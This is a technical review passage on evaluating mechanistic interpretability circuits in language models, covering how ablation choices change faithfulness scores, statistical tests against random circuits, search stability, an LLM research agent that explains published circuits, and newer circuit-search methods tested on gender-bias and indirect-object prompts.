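They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then rescored the indirect object circuit in several ways. Wang and colleagues had reported 87 percent, using mean ablation of whole heads and treating token positions separately.

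| Change to the method | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Remove edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Insert activations from another prompt instead of an average | Lower, though not significantly for edges |
| Treat all token positions alike | Lower |
| Compute the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

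The first change, from removing heads to removing edges, matters most for this circuit. Removing a head changes the input of every later component that reads from it, while removing an edge changes the input of only one. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so removing edges at those positions tests their claim most directly. In that test, the median score was well over 100 percent, meaning the circuit as they described it did better than the full model. This suggests that their description omits connections that normally lower the right answer's score.

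The averaging method, listed in the last row of the table, can change the result greatly. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 0.6. Dividing the totals gives 3.6 / 4.2, or 86 percent. Averaging the separate percentages, 75 and 300, gives 188 percent. When the full model's logit difference on a prompt is close to zero, the percentage can be enormous, and Miller and colleagues saw some in the tens of thousands.

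They consider the spread between prompts a serious problem, because a circuit can match the model on average while doing much better on some prompts and much worse on others. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that this spread is largely harmless and that the extreme scores often come from how researchers define the measure. The example above supports this for outliers. But Miller and colleagues also found that scores for the middle half of the prompts could span up to 50 percentage points, which near-zero denominators seem less likely to explain. Reporting the circuit's and the model's raw logit differences for each prompt would avoid the division.

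The choice of replacement can also change the task. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia-2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they replaced the whole model's activations with averages, accuracy fell to about 33 percent, the level of guessing. When they used activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it fell to zero, because the replacements supplied a wrong answer. The circuit scored zero in that test too. (The researchers who found it were trying to locate the recall of facts, not to find a complete circuit, so this doesn't refute their claim.)

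Replacing the other components' activations with averages tests whether a circuit can produce the answer when those components carry no information about it, while replacing them with activations from another prompt can push the model towards a different answer. Africa used randomly chosen activations and credits this choice to Wang and colleagues, but they scored their circuit with averages. The two studies' scores therefore wouldn't be comparable even if they used the same measure.

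Miller and colleagues confirmed the problem in tiny transformers compiled from short programs, where the correct circuit was known. In one, a connection carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same in every prompt. The connection belongs in the circuit if ablation means setting it to zero, which destroys this information, but it can be left out if ablation means using activations from another prompt, which preserves it. When the definition of the correct circuit matched the ablation, all three search algorithms they tested recovered the circuit perfectly. The acronym task has the same ambiguity, since GPT-2 small needed far more heads when the pruned heads were set to zero than when they were replaced with averages.

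Faithfulness scores can also be far from the ideal value of 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which studies how models process temporarily ambiguous sentences, reports scores of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for one in a Gemma model.

### Comparing a circuit with chance

A score of 87 percent means little without knowing what a random part of the model would achieve. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed statistical tests that provide such comparisons. Three of them describe an ideal circuit:

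- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the prompts. The test allows the circuit's share to be between 40 and 60 percent.
- **Independence.** After removing the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance on the same prompts.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to the circuit and that presumably does nothing.

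They applied these tests to two circuits in compiled transformers, two in small trained transformers and two in GPT-2 small. Of the circuits in small trained transformers, one performs induction, which means repeating what followed an earlier copy of the current token, and the other predicts argument names in Python documentation.

| Circuit | Prompts on which it beats the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
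|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Identical by design | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Comparing years | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The Python circuit's minimality result is doubtful. The main text reports a pass, but according to the appendix, only the induction and compiled circuits passed, and fewer than half of the Python circuit's edges could be distinguished from random ones.

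A good circuit can fail the equivalence test, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the full model and ignores by how much. A circuit that reproduced 99 percent of the logit difference on every prompt would fail, while one that doubled it on half the prompts and lost it on the other half would pass. A circuit can also pass because there were too few prompts to detect a difference. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real differences.

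More encouragingly, both GPT-2 circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's edges, so their scores aren't luck. But the researchers could remove about 20 percent of the edges from the indirect object circuit, and about 50 percent from the circuit for comparing years, with little loss of faithfulness. Both circuits therefore contain important parts of the mechanism, but also connections that the task doesn't need.

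The damage caused by removing a circuit was weaker evidence. Removing either GPT-2 circuit did more harm than removing the entire model when the removed activations were replaced with activations from corrupted prompts. This did not happen when they were replaced with zeros, so the result comes from the replacement values rather than from the circuits.

Neither Shi and colleagues nor Miller and colleagues tested the circuits for pronouns, acronyms, sequences, verb agreement or attribute tracking. A few of the original studies include random comparisons. Prakash and colleagues compared their circuit with random sets of heads, and Lepori and colleagues removed random neurons as a control. The acronym and verb circuits lack even this basic comparison. Running it would take little computing, since Shi and colleagues' public software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics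 card.

### The indirect object circuit on altered prompts

A circuit may pass every test on the prompts used to find it and still describe the wrong algorithm. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by adding a second mention of the right answer to the usual kind of prompt, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary was happy ...". The published algorithm discards the repeated name and outputs the other, so it should have no answer when both names occur twice.

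They generated 200 prompts of each kind, including a version with two extra mentions of Mary, and compared the logit differences of the full model and the original circuit.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit divided by model | After adding edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original form | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | – |
| One extra "Mary" | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 0.77 |
| Two extra "Mary"s | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.79 |

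The extra mentions make the task harder for GPT-2 small, as the published algorithm would predict, but barely affect the circuit because of how researchers isolate it. In the circuit's description, only the second "John" has a path to the heads that detect repetition. Ablating all the other paths removes the information that "Mary" is repeated too, so the circuit can suppress only "John", leaving "Mary", the correct answer.

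Attention patterns confirm this. In the full model, head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much.

Nainani and colleagues then looked for circuits that match the model on the new prompts. These circuits contained all 26 original heads and needed only 10 extra edges for prompts with one additional "Mary" and 20 for prompts with two. The researchers conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. The heads do generalise, but the original set of edges was incomplete, and the three-step algorithm doesn't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The researchers traced part of this choice to head 2.2, which favours whichever name comes first.

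The same artefact could affect any circuit that specifies token positions. For the pronoun task, one test would be the sentence "So Dave, unlike Sarah, is a really great friend, isn't". If the circuit gets gender information only from the position of "Dave", the ablation would hide "Sarah", and the circuit could do better than the model with no way to choose the right person. No one seems to have tried such sentences on the pronoun circuit.

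### Testing the search as well as the circuit

More recent work asks whether the same search would find the same circuit again. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an average in a survey. The researcher repeats the search with different data, corrupted prompts or settings, and compares the resulting sets of edges using the Jaccard index:

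J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in either circuit).

For example, the original indirect object circuit has 110 edges. All of them are in the 120-edge circuit for prompts with one extra "Mary", so J is 110/120, or 0.92. The study also measures how much the circuits' errors vary, since two circuits with different edges may perform equally well.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces a search method that gives more consistent results when the sample of prompts changes. Rewording the prompts is a harder problem because different templates tend to activate different circuits, so it may be difficult to find one circuit for everything people would call the same task. This seems to conflict with the reuse that Nainani and colleagues found, but they inserted short sentences into a familiar frame and built on the existing circuit, and completely different wording could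 change the circuit more.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a discovered circuit will remain stable when the dataset changes. It contrasts this with work by Hadad and colleagues, who use formal verification to guarantee that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to its input. Such guarantees would be useful for small datasets like the 100 pronoun prompts, but they can't correct a poorly chosen baseline such as "That person".

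### What a new test of the acronym circuit would need

García-Carrasco and colleagues found eight heads using 800 acronym prompts, then showed that these heads match the full model on the same kind of prompt. They also used that dataset to calculate the averages for the ablation.

The simplest open question is whether the heads were chosen partly by chance. Finding the circuit on 400 prompts and scoring it on the other 400 would answer this. The letter movers would almost certainly still be selected, because their effects are large. The fuzzy previous token heads are less certain, since their effects are small and many other heads have similar effects.

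Every prompt has three two-token words after "The". The averages preserve this layout, so the eight heads may still rely on positional information from ablated heads. Splitting the dataset wouldn't test this, because both halves would have the same layout. A stronger test would take the averages from prompts with introductions of different lengths, so that a given position doesn't always hold the same kind of token. If performance fell, the circuit would need additional heads to track the layout.

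The made-up words partly address this concern because they varied in length, but García-Carrasco and colleagues don't explain how they lined up positions when calculating the averages. Even those prompts had three capitalised words, whereas real names such as "Department of Defense (DOD)" often include a small word that the acronym may use or skip. The eight heads might find the right letters in such names, or GPT-2 might need other heads to select which words contribute a letter.

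A harder test with the same layout would replace the activations of the heads outside the circuit with those from the study's corrupted prompt, "The Ego Icy Tandem (BJ", which changes all the words and the earlier letters of "The Cane Knee Lender (CK". Any of these heads that carry the next letter would then favour "T" instead of "L". If the eight heads in the circuit still produced "L" as reliably as the full model, other routes for the letter would be unimportant. A large drop would mean that some of the 136 ablated heads can also carry the letter, which averaging their activations had hidden.

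## Use as test cases for new methods and research agents

Researchers can also use published circuits to test new methods for finding or explaining circuits. They run the method on a task that others have already studied by hand and score how well its results agree with the published ones. Suppose a search method picks ten heads for indirect object identification, and eight of them are among the 26 in the published circuit. Its precision is 8/10 and its recall is 8/26.

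A method may match a known circuit on one task only because its inventors adjusted its threshold, prompts or measure until it did. Testing the method on a second, less famous task is a check on this. Zheng and colleagues, for example, tested their search method on acronyms as well as indirect objects.

However, few people have tested the less famous circuits, and this kind of scoring rewards agreement with the published account even if that account is wrong. If a language model does the research, its training data may have included the answer.

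### An agent that explains circuits

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues released a study of both problems. They built a research agent on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 language model from Anthropic, and gave it six published circuits. The agent receives the list of components in each circuit, rather than searching for them, and has to work out what each one does.

| Task | Model | Components | Published groups |
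|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Indirect object | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Comparing years | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 feed-forward layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | GPT-2 medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Objects in boxes | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

(The first row leaves out the eight backup name movers.)

The agent analyses one component at a time:

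1. It receives 20 prompts, the component's layer and head number, and the token position to examine. It also gets some initial results for ten of the prompts.
2. It interprets the results and writes down several hypotheses about what the component does.
3. It requests experiments to test them, and a separate program runs these and returns the results.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it is ready to write a final description. On average this took 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls per component.

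The agent has four tools. Three were also used in the human studies: a display of where a head attends, the logit lens and activation patching. The fourth lists a prompt's tokens and their positions. The agent can also write its own prompts. When it studied head 9.9, a name mover, it tried "The company and the client discussed terms. The company sent a proposal to" to see whether the head responds to anything besides people.

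After the agent has described every component, Claude groups the descriptions by function, separately for each token position and without running further experiments.

For comparison, Haklay and colleagues built a one-shot system that applies the same tools to ten prompts in a fixed way, choosing the prompts for patching at random. The system gives Claude all the results at once, and Claude must describe the component without running follow-up experiments.

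### Three measures of agreement

A second language model, GPT-5, acts as the judge. It reads each description and picks the published description that fits best. The study then uses three measures:

- **Component functionality accuracy** is the share of components whose description the judge matches to the right published group.
- **Cluster functionality accuracy** does the same for the descriptions of whole groups. For each group the system proposes, it takes the share of members that belong to the published group the judge chose, then averages over the groups.
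- **Component assignment accuracy** ignores the descriptions. It pairs proposed groups with published ones in whatever way gives the most matches, then counts the share of components in the right group.

The acronym circuit, for example, has four letter movers, three fuzzy previous token heads and the information bridge head 5.8. If a system groups 5.8 with the letter movers but gets the other group right, and the judge recognises both descriptions, cluster functionality accuracy is the average of 4/5 and 3/3, or 90 percent. Component assignment accuracy is 7/8, or 88 percent.

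Haklay and colleagues ran each circuit analysis three times and grouped each set of descriptions five times. The agent and the one-shot system often agreed fairly well with the published accounts but rarely matched them completely, and overall the agent did no better than the one-shot system. The accuracies for acronyms and the other tasks appear only in a bar chart without printed values.

High accuracies on these measures can be less impressive than they look. The letter movers and 5.8 all work at the last position, while the fuzzy previous token heads work at an earlier one. If the system receives those positions, it can reach the 7/8 in the example without any experiments by grouping heads by position. The same method would get 59 of the 64 entries right for the box circuit. The study doesn't report this baseline. On component functionality accuracy, a simple baseline that describes every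 head in the acronym circuit as a letter mover would score 50 percent.

The judge also has to choose one of the published descriptions, so a partly wrong explanation can still get full marks. In one run, the agent concluded that head 9.9 identifies the human recipient of an action. It added that the head encodes position or structure rather than the identity of a name, because patching hadn't transferred specific names. But the agent's own logit lens results showed the head strongly promoting the name it attended to, which is what Wang and colleagues mean by a name mover. A judge choosing among the six published descriptions would probably still match this account to the name movers.

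The measures also cover only the final answer, so they don't reflect good research practice. The agent writes new prompts to test whether its hypotheses generalise, which Haklay and colleagues see as an advantage over the one-shot system, which can't do this. The scores don't show whether these extra experiments led to better explanations that differ from the answer key.

### When the published label is doubtful

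Some disagreements seem to come from errors in the reference labels. Head 2.6 in Pythia-160M was labeled a previous token head in an earlier study, but the agent didn't consistently find that pattern. In 150 passages of ordinary text, Haklay and colleagues found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. But the label came from indirect object prompts, so the head could still act as a previous token head on that task.

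They also examined the 40 value fetchers in the box circuit, the heads that are supposed to attend to the right object and copy it. Only 12 of these heads attended most strongly to the right object in more than half of the 500 examples. Head 15.5 did so in 90 percent of the examples and head 14.13 in 2 percent. For five of the heads, the token their output promoted most was usually a wrong object from the prompt.

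The patching results were more favourable. If a head works against the right answer, replacing its output should make that answer more likely. For each value fetcher, this happened in at most 18 percent of cases, so none of them regularly works against the right answer. LLaMA-7B also gets about a third of these questions wrong, and some of the misdirected attention may come from those prompts. Still, the label "value fetcher" seems too simple for such a large group of heads.

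Haklay and colleagues don't report a similar check for acronyms, but the acronym answer key has its own problems. According to the key, the fuzzy previous token heads attend to the previous word's capital letter. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that they attend to the token before, or slightly further back, which is often the rest of the previous word. The key also omits that heads 8.11 and 10.10 carry information about earlier words as a second role, so an agent that noticed and emphasised this could lose marks for a correct observation.

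### Whether the model already knows the answer

To test for memorisation, Haklay and colleagues asked Claude to describe the indirect object circuit without experiments or web access. It named all 16 heads in five of the six published groups, and its only additions were heads 1.4 and 2.2, which it wrongly listed as duplicate token heads. GPT-5, the judge, also reproduced parts of the circuit, but with more mistakes, such as listing 7.6 as an S-inhibition head.

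This knowledge was hard to notice in the results. Claude didn't mention recognising the task during its analysis, and most of its descriptions avoided the published terms, though a one-shot description of head 9.9 used the phrase "name mover". Its answers were also imperfect, even though it could have recited most of the circuit. Imperfect scores and original wording are therefore poor evidence that a model worked something out for itself.

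For the box task, Claude repeatedly answered that it didn't recognise the circuit and couldn't name its heads. It then guessed that such a circuit would need early heads to link each object to its box, later heads to find the entry for the box in the question, and final heads to copy the object. This is close enough to the published account to earn some credit. A well-informed guess can get this close because the prompts nearly determine the broad outline and only a few kinds of attention head appear in this literature.

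The study doesn't report a recall test for acronyms. The circuit was published in 2024, before Claude Opus 4.1, so the model's training data may have included it. Even without remembering the paper, a model could guess that some heads copy letters and others track the previous word. The head numbers also give clues, because heads that copy an answer into the output tend to be in late layers and previous token heads in early ones. Asking Claude to assign roles from the task and the head numbers alone would show how many of the eight heads it gets right by recall or guesswork. Giving the heads arbitrary numbers would then remove the clues in the numbers.

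Haklay and colleagues did test whether the systems use their experimental results at all, though only on indirect objects in GPT-2 small. They mixed each result with a randomly scrambled copy of itself:

noisy result = (1 − α) × original + α × scrambled.

At α = 0 the result is intact, and at α = 1 it is completely scrambled. Accuracy barely changed at low noise but fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7, whereas a system that relied only on memory would have done about equally well at every noise level.

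The results may have been stable below 0.7 because the systems relied on memory for what the noise obscured, or because they could still infer it from the noisy data. Suppose a head gives 0.8 of its attention to the right name and α is 0.7. The name keeps a weight of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 from the original, while some random token gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from the scrambled copy. This is misleading on one prompt, but over ten prompts the name gets its 0.24 every time, while the false peak moves if the scrambling differs each time.

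The fall above 0.7 shows that memory alone doesn't produce the answers, but memory could still play a part when the results are clean. Claude was told to base its conclusions only on the experiments, so it might follow scrambled results even if it knew the right answer. Clean results might also remind it of a circuit it had already seen.

### The swap test

Haklay and colleagues designed their swap test to score a grouping without an answer key. It measures how much the model's predictions change when two heads exchange their QK weights and, separately, their OV weights. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

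dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV).

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the swap leaves the prediction unchanged.

The distances then give every head a silhouette score. If a is the head's average distance to the others in its group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

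A head with an average distance of 0.2 to its own group and 0.3 to the nearest other group gets a score of (0.3 − 0.2) / 0.3 = 0.33. A negative score means the head is more interchangeable with another group than with its own. The score for a whole grouping is the average over its heads.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, mean / best | One-shot, mean / best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
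| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 / 0.12 | −0.08 / 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.15 | 0.00 / 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 / 0.30 | 0.00 / 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.06 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 / −0.09 | −0.09 / −0.08 |

The published groups score higher than random ones in every circuit, which is some evidence that the human labels reflect real differences between heads. For coloured objects, however, the published groups score almost zero.

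Random groups are a weaker baseline than they seem. They match the systems' groups in size but apparently mix heads from different token positions, which the systems never do, so some of the systems' advantage could come from position alone. The test also doesn't control for depth. A head in layer 1 learned to read a very different residual stream from a head in layer 10, so swapping their weights might do damage even if they performed similar operations. In the acronym circuit, the fuzzy previous token heads are in layers 1, 2 and 4 and the letter movers are in layers 8 to 11, so depth could account for part of the published groups' score.

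The agent's best acronym score shows that at least one way of dividing the eight heads fits the swap distances better than the published one. It is much weaker evidence that the agent understood the circuit better than García-Carrasco and colleagues did, because the agent had 15 attempts. The scores from those attempts had a spread of 0.17 (presumably the standard deviation). If such scores are normally distributed, the best of 15 would average about 0.27.

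By the usual convention, the silhouette score gives 0 to a head that is alone in its group. Head 5.8 is alone in the published grouping, so a system could raise its score just by moving head 5.8 to another group. The one-shot system's best score was also exactly 0.30, so the two systems may have found the same grouping. A likely candidate is the simple division by token position, but the paper doesn't print the grouping, so we can't check.

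The silhouette score also does not depend on the descriptions. A system that divided the heads perfectly would get the same score even if it explained every group incorrectly.

The test may be more useful for choosing between runs. For acronyms, groupings with higher silhouette scores tended to agree better with the published groups. The rank correlation was 0.51, which means the two measures put about three quarters of pairs of runs in the same order, ignoring ties. Someone studying a new circuit could therefore run an agent many times and keep the grouping with the highest score. But the correlation varied a lot between circuits, from 0.74 for indirect objects in GPT-2 small to only 0.03 in Pythia-160M, so a researcher with a new circuit wouldn't know in advance whether to trust the score.

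### Search methods on gender-bias prompts

The agent starts with a list of components, while other new methods have to find the components themselves. The inventors of some of these methods have tested them on pronouns and occupations, but without using the published gender circuits as the correct answers.

The twelve-task comparison by Zhang and colleagues, which found overlap between occupation and name prompts, was also a test of a new search method, spectral circuit analysis. The method needs no corrupted prompts to find a circuit. This would be a real advantage for pronouns, where the choice between "That person" and "So Sarah" affects which components a search finds. It works as follows:

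1. Take 100 prompts for a task and write five paraphrases of each.
2. For each paraphrase, compute the gradient of the task's loss, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the answer. Average the five gradients, so that effects of the wording tend to cancel.
3. Within each layer, treat the attention heads as one block and the feed-forward weights as another. Use singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for 95 percent of the gradients' total size in that block.
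4. Score each head by multiplying two numbers: how consistently the block's gradients point the same way across prompts, and how large a part the head has in the main directions.

The gender prompts include "The photographer wished that", corrupted to "The man wished that", and "After the long meeting, Ronald said that", corrupted by replacing "Ronald" with "Amy". The second pair uses the opposite-gender baseline that Nanda recommended for the name task. The search ignores the corrupted versions, but the evaluation requires them.

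Zhang and colleagues don't compare the resulting heads with a published gender circuit. They patch the K highest-ranked attention heads and measure how much of the effect remains:

r(K) = (M_K − M_all) / (M_none − M_all).

M is the task measure, such as the logit difference between "he" and "she", after patching the top K heads, all 144 heads or none. The score is 1 with no heads patched and 0 with all of them patched, and a good ranking makes it fall quickly. A method therefore succeeds if its top heads have a large effect on the pronoun, even if earlier studies found different heads.

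The paper describes the patching inconsistently, in one place as restoring clean activations in a corrupted run and in another as inserting corrupted activations into a clean run. The score falls from 1 to 0 either way, so it is unclear whether it shows that the top heads are enough to restore the behaviour, as the first version would, or that the behaviour depends on them, as the second would.

The comparison is with three versions of edge attribution patching, two of which average the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. The values below are approximate and come from the paper's discussion of its plots.

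| Prompts | Model | Spectral circuit analysis | Edge attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | GPT-2 small | Better than all three versions within the top ten heads | – |
| Names | GPT-2 small | Reaches 0.2 after 20 to 40 heads | Reaches 0.2 after 5 to 15 heads |
| Both | Pythia-160M | Reaches 0.4 to 0.5 after 5 to 10 heads, then stalls until 30 to 50 | Near zero after 20 heads |

(In the last two rows, the figures for edge attribution patching are for the versions with averaged gradients.)

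The new method did well on occupations in GPT-2 small, less well on names, and less well on both in Pythia. The scoring favours its rivals in one respect, because they search with the same kind of corrupted prompt that the evaluation uses. A head that responds to the difference between "photographer" and "man" will rank highly in their search and also count as important when it is patched in the evaluation. The new method's results are respectable because it came close to its rivals without using that contrast.

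Zhang and colleagues checked the heads against a published circuit only for the indirect object task. The ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to that circuit, as did the top ten from one version of edge attribution patching. The new method did worse further down the ranking. Its average precision, which is higher when all 26 published heads rank near the top, was 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for edge attribution patching and about 0.18 for a random order. It performed poorly on induction and duplicate token heads, which act before the last position.

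A similar check for names would be to see where the new method ranks the heads found on Mathwin and Corlouer's prompts. A mismatch would be hard to interpret because the sentences and the corrupted prompts both differ. Agreement would be more informative, since two quite different searches would have found the same heads.

### Bias as the behaviour to reproduce

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, also tested a search method on gender bias, but in Llama-3-8B rather than GPT-2. They set out to fix a weakness in most automatic searches, which give each connection one score for the whole prompt. If a connection has an effect of +100 at one word and −100 at another, the total is zero and the search discards it. A connection with a small effect at every word can also outrank one that is essential at a single word.

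In tests on indirect objects in GPT-2 small, preventing positive and negative effects from cancelling changed about 17 percent of the connections ranked in the top 1 percent. Ranking connections by their largest effect at any one position, instead of their total effect, changed a similar share. Using a different sample of prompts changed only about 4 percent.

The method scores each connection separately at each position and includes connections between positions. This is simple when every prompt has the same layout. For more varied prompts, the method divides each sentence into labelled spans, such as the subject or the starting year, and treats each span as one position. A language model can propose the spans and apply them to the prompts.

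The gender prompts come from WinoBias. One reads "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by "The pronoun she refers to the". The right answer is "doctor", because someone with too many apples would give them away. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues kept only prompts on which Llama gave the stereotypical answer, which is "nurse" in this example.

The main score, hard faithfulness, is the share of prompts on which the circuit's top answer matches the full model's, so a circuit gets credit for making the same mistakes as the model. The study used 500 prompts to find each circuit and a separate 500 to score it.

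The position-aware circuits reached high faithfulness with far fewer connections than the others, though the paper shows the WinoBias scores only as curves. Spans proposed by a language model worked about as well as spans designed by people, provided the language model was also told which words most affected Llama's answer.

Position-aware circuits have fewer connections partly because of how the method counts them. An ordinary circuit has to include a connection at every position, even if it matters at only one, while a position-aware circuit can leave out the rest. Leaving them out is still useful for explaining the mechanism. For example, the explanation of the name circuit in GPT-2 small depends on knowing that certain heads act at "is" and others at the end of the prompt.

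High faithfulness doesn't show that these components are specific to bias. A circuit that outputs "nurse" also has to process the question format, find the two occupations and copy one of them. Running the same circuit on prompts where the stereotypical answer is correct would show how much of it is used for resolving pronouns in general.

### Tools tested on indirect objects

Researchers still try many new tools first, and sometimes only, on the indirect object task. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues used it in both of their models and also used the year comparison task in GPT-2 small. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) used it in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* to test a tool for explaining a model's mistakes. They ran GPT-2 small on 300 prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activity before layer 8 into 24,576 features. They then looked for features that were more active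 when the model failed.

The strongest one was automatically labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active almost only when the object was "the keys", and the model failed on 93 percent of those prompts, compared with 7.5 percent of the rest. An obvious explanation would be that the model represents door keys as encryption keys, which interferes with identifying the right name.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested this explanation and rejected it. Accuracy on those prompts didn't improve when they removed the feature; it went from 6.7 to 4.4 percent. The model's raw activations predicted failure as well as the features did. When they repeated the analysis with five sets of randomly generated prompts, the model had trouble with "the keys" every time, but this feature ranked first only once.

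The scoring may explain some of the failures. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted an answer as correct only if the first word the model wrote was the right name, so a sensible continuation such as "gave the keys to the" would count as a failure. The model got 79.7 percent right on their test, far below the 99.3 percent that Wang and colleagues measured by comparing only the two names. Checking what the model wrote after "the keys" would show how many of the failures were wrong names.
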